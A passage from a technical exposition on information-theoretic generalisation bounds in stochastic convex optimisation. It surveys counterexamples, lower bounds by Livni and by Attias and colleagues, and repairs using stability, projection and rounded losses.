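|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20,000 | 0.100 | 2.35 | 3.54 |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10^8 | 0.010 | 2.35 | 4.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 × 10^12 | 0.001 | 2.35 | 5.57 |

Any two losses in this problem differ by at most 2, so both bounds are useless at every sample size. Conditioning on one pair at a time does not help, because each pair already gives almost log 2 of information. Using the losses in place of the output does not help either, because the training example in each pair can be identified by its loss of −1/√n, while the ghost example has a loss of zero.

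The loss here is linear, so it is convex, Lipschitz and infinitely smooth, and it lies between −1 and 1. Adding any other condition that bounded linear functions satisfy would not change the table. The problem is that the dependence term grows as fast as n while the range of the loss stays fixed.

### Can noise hide the training data?

If the exact output contains too much information about the training data, the analyst can add virtual noise to it, as for plain SGD, and account in the bound for the resulting change in the empirical and population risks. Haghifam and colleagues show that this can fail at every noise level, even if the analyst chooses the level knowing the data distribution.

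In their second problem the examples are strings of d fair random bits, with d = 1.5n²·2^n. The loss is

Σ_k z_k w_k² + λ⟨w,z⟩ + max(0, largest coordinate of w),

where λ is a tiny constant. This loss is convex and 4-Lipschitz on the unit ball. About 1.5n² coordinates are zero in every training example. The quadratic term does not act on them, so gradient descent moves each of them to a value of size 1/(n√(5n)), while the others stay much closer to zero.

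For n = 100, there are about 15,000 such coordinates among 1.9 × 10^34, and their values are about 0.00045. Noise with variance s² in every coordinate adds about ds²/2 to the population risk, so s must be well below 10^(−17) to leave the risk unchanged, which is far too small to hide values of 0.00045. Anyone who knows these coordinates can therefore identify the ghosts, because a ghost almost certainly has a 1 in at least one of them.

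The CMI is therefore of order n and I(S;W) of order n³, unless the noise is large enough to change the risks by a constant. In either case the resulting bound stays above a constant, while gen is of order 1/√n. The loss has a kink, and Haghifam and colleagues leave open whether adding noise can also fail for smooth or strongly convex losses.

### What every accurate algorithm must reveal

These constructions apply only to gradient descent. In the one-hot problem, an algorithm that always returned the zero vector would have an excess risk of only 1/√d, or 0.007 for n = 100, and its output would contain no information about the data. A lower bound for all algorithms must therefore require them to be accurate across a family of distributions.

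Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, uses the loss ‖w − z‖² on the unit ball. The examples are vectors whose coordinates are independently 1/√d or −1/√d, with unknown means. Suppose an algorithm with n examples has expected excess risk at most ε < 1/54 on every distribution. Then for some distribution in the family, up to logarithms,

I(S;W) ≥ Σ_i I(W;Z_i) ≥ constant × d/(ε⁵n⁶).

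The proof uses a fingerprinting lemma from privacy research. Because the algorithm does not know a coordinate's mean, an output that follows the mean closely must be correlated with the training examples in that coordinate. Livni then shows that correlated variables share information. If |X| ≤ 1, E[X] = 0, E[Y²] ≤ 1 and E[XY] = β, then I(X;Y) ≥ β⁴/8. Summing over the coordinates gives the factor d.

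The lemma can be sharpened to I(X;Y) ≥ β²/2. By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, the mean of X given Y = y is at most √(2D) in size, where D is the relative entropy between the conditional and unconditional distributions of X. Averaging over Y with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the result. The rest of Livni's proof then yields a bound of order d/(εn)³, or order d for an algorithm with excess risk 1/n.

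The sample mean is such an algorithm, and it attains this order. As with normal data, the terms I(W;Z_i) sum to about d/2 if the coordinates have mean zero. The loss lies between 0 and 4, so we can take σ = 2, which gives an individual-sample bound of 2√(d/n). For n = 100 and d = 10,000, the bound is 20, while gen is 2/n = 0.02.

When the coordinates of z are independent, σ can be much smaller. Only the term −2⟨w,z⟩ matters for gen, and by Hoeffding's lemma it is sub-Gaussian with parameter 2/√d for every w in the unit ball. With σ = 2/√d, the bound for the sample mean is 2/√n, or 0.2, in any dimension, because the information grows in proportion to d while σ² shrinks in proportion to 1/d. Livni's result therefore undermines bounds that use only the range of the loss, but not every bound that contains the information.

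Livni points out that this is an easy problem, because every algorithm has a gap of order 1/√n at most, in any dimension.

CMI cannot exceed n log 2 in any dimension, so Livni asked whether bounds based on it could do better. Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, answered no. Their loss is −⟨w,z⟩ with the same kind of sign vectors. Suppose an algorithm has excess risk at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ on every distribution, where δ ≤ ε and ε is below a universal constant. If d is at least of order n² log n, there is a distribution with

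CMI ≥ constant × 1/ε².

The best algorithms need on the order of 1/ε² examples. At that sample size, the CMI is a constant fraction of its maximum, so the bound LR√(8·CMI/n) does not shrink.

With more data, an algorithm can train on a random subset of order 1/ε² examples, which keeps the CMI at that order. The CMI bound is then of order 1/(ε√n), which matches the accuracy ε only when ε is of order n^(−1/4). This is much worse than the 1/√n achievable with the same data.

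Strong convexity does not help either. A loss is 1-strongly convex in w if it exceeds each of its tangents by at least half the squared distance from the point of contact. Algorithms then need only on the order of 1/ε examples. Attias and colleagues show that the CMI must also be at least of order 1/ε if δ is below order 1/n² and d is again at least of order n² log n. The required information and sample size fall together, so their ratio stays constant.

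The sample mean shows why high dimension matters. For data with mean zero, the inner product of the sample mean with a training example is 1/n plus random noise of size 1/√(nd). For a ghost example, drawn fresh from the same distribution, the inner product is only noise. When n = 100 and d = 10,000, the 1/n term is 0.01 and the noise is 0.001, so the two examples are easy to tell apart. Attias and colleagues use the same idea in an attack that identifies a constant fraction of the training examples of any algorithm with optimal sample size, and rarely mistakes a fresh example for a training example.

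### Combining information with stability

The failing bounds multiply a large information term by the full range of the loss. If the algorithm is stable, one training example affects the loss only slightly, and a bound can use the size of this effect instead of the full range.

Fix the supersample and all coins except U_i. A deterministic algorithm then has two possible outputs, w_0 and w_1, depending on that coin. Let v be their midpoint. It does not depend on U_i, so subtracting l(v,z) from the loss does not change the i-th term of gen. What remains of the loss difference D_i is at most L‖w_0 − w_1‖ in size. The Donsker–Varadhan argument now gives

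|gen| ≤ (1/n) Σ_i E[L‖w_0 − w_1‖·√(2I_i)],

where I_i ≤ log 2 is the information that the output carries about U_i with everything else fixed.

In the one-hot problem, exchanging one example moves the output by about √(2/n). The bound is therefore about 1.67/√n, which has the right order even though I_i is as large as possible. The information term does not help, because the bound also holds without the factor √(2I_i) and is then smaller, at 1.41/√n. The Wasserstein bound for losses that are Lipschitz in the hypothesis also gives at most 1.41/√n here, because exchanging one example moves the output so little.

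*Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi, 2025) credits Wang and Mao with answering the counterexample for gradient descent through a condition called sample-conditioned hypothesis stability.

### Projecting and compressing the output

Sefidgaran and colleagues propose a different repair, which does not require a stable algorithm. They use a random matrix that does not depend on the data to project the output to a much lower dimension, then compress the result, for example by adding noise, and map it back. Their bound combines the CMI of the compressed output, the average squared loss difference of the hypothesis it represents, and the change in gen caused by the compression.

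For the loss −L⟨w,z⟩ with examples in the unit ball, projecting to one dimension is enough to prove that gen ≤ 8LR/√n for every algorithm, data distribution and dimension. The result also covers the squared-distance loss and the strongly convex loss of Attias and colleagues, because they differ from a linear loss only by terms that depend on w alone or z alone.

A simpler calculation shows why compression works here. Add independent normal noise with variance s² to each coordinate of W, without forcing the result back into the ball. For a linear loss this leaves gen unchanged, because the noise has mean zero and is independent of the data. The noisy output carries at most R²/(2s²) nats about the training set. Under the product distribution its loss is sub-Gaussian with σ² = L²(R² + s²), in any dimension. The individual-sample bound is then at most

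|gen| ≤ LR√((R² + s²)/(s²n)),

which tends to LR/√n as s grows.

The noise gives the hypothesis a norm of roughly s√d, but its loss on any one example changes only by a normal variable of size Ls. The uniform bound LR does not capture this, because it applies only inside the ball. Haghifam and colleagues return their noisy output to the ball, and their loss is not linear.

The linear case can be bounded without information theory, however. There gen is L·E⟨W, z̄ − m⟩, where z̄ is the sample mean and m is the population mean. This is at most LR times the expected length of z̄ − m, which is at most 1/√n. The bound is therefore LR/√n for every algorithm, with a constant eight times smaller than the one from projection.

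For strongly convex losses, projection still gives a bound of order 1/√n, so it cannot explain excess risks of order 1/n. For a wider class of generalised linear losses that need not be convex, Sefidgaran and colleagues obtain a bound of order n^(−1/4).

They also show that any algorithm for the linear problem has a compressed version with nearly the same generalisation gap, and that no attack can reliably identify the compressed version's training data. This does not contradict Attias and colleagues, because the compressed hypothesis lies far outside the ball and a small gap does not make it accurate. Its squared length grows like the ratio of the original dimension to the projected one.

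### Rounding the losses

Bounds can also use less of what the algorithm reveals. Lu and colleagues rank the quantities researchers have tried, from the loosest bound to the tightest: predictions on the supersample, losses on the supersample, loss differences, and losses randomly rounded to 0 or 1. The last gives Dong and colleagues' exact formula for the generalisation gap.

In the one-hot problem, only the rounding helps. With the loss rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and n = 100, a training example has loss 0.45 and a ghost has loss 0.5. The exact loss reveals the coin almost perfectly and carries 0.69 nats of information about it. After rounding, the loss is 1 with probability 0.45 for a training example and 0.5 for a ghost, so it carries only 0.00125 nats. Even the ordinary square-root bound then gives 2 × √(2 × 0.00125) = 0.100, which agrees with the true gap.

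As with the exact formula, this becomes a guarantee only if a separate argument bounds the information in the rounded losses.

### Accuracy also forces information into the loss differences

The lower bounds for all algorithms concern the output W. The loss differences X_i may contain much less information, so these bounds do not rule out an accurate algorithm whose loss differences do not reveal its training data. In October 2026, Yueksel proved that no such algorithm exists for a large class of linear predictors.

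The loss is φ(⟨w,z⟩) + g(w), where φ is smooth and convex with a non-zero slope at zero, like the logistic loss. The curvature and growth of the penalty g both follow a power r ≥ 2. The examples are again sign vectors with independent coordinates, and d is at least a constant times n. The algorithm returns weights in the unit ball, has expected excess risk at most ε on every distribution in the family, and uses the optimal sample size, of order ε^(−2+2/r), or 1/ε for a quadratic penalty.

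An observer sees each X_i with added normal noise of standard deviation τ. For the worst distribution in the family, Yueksel shows that the information these noisy differences carry about the coins lies between two constant multiples of

n/(1 + (τ/ε)²).

The same holds without a penalty at sample size 1/ε². Without noise, the loss differences therefore reveal a constant fraction of all n coins, and with noise of size ε they still reveal a constant fraction.

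The proof uses the inequality (E[ε_iX_i])² ≤ 2E[X_i²]·I(X_i;U_i) as a lower bound on I(X_i;U_i). If the algorithm is accurate across the family, then the average of ε_iX_i, which is gen, is at least of order ε under a suitable average over the family, and the average of X_i² is at most of order ε². The information per pair is then at least of order ε²/ε², a constant. Accuracy on a single distribution would not be enough, because an algorithm that always returned the best hypothesis for that distribution would reveal nothing about the sample.

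A bound that multiplies this information by the range of the loss therefore stays above a constant, although the gap of every algorithm in the class is of order 1/√n. Replacing the range with the second moment of X_i restores the right order on average over the family, but so does using the root-mean-square of X_i alone, with no information term. In the worst case, each pair carries at least a constant amount of information, so the information can improve the simpler bound by at most a constant factor. Noise as large as the range also gives a bound of order ε, but a bound without an information term is again just as good.

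Yueksel measured this for squared-penalty regression with n from 50 to 3,000 and d = 64n. The loss differences carried about 0.9 bits of information per pair, out of a maximum of 1. The bounds that use the range were 128 to 6,290 times the generalisation gap, while the root-mean-square bound was only 12–13% above it.

The theorem does not cover bounds based on rounded losses, stability or projection, which use other quantities. It also requires high dimension. If d is much smaller than n/log n, an algorithm can round its weights to a grid with spacing of order ε, which at most doubles the allowed excess risk. Its loss differences then carry at most about d log(1/ε) nats of information, far fewer than n, so the information term can again give a small bound.
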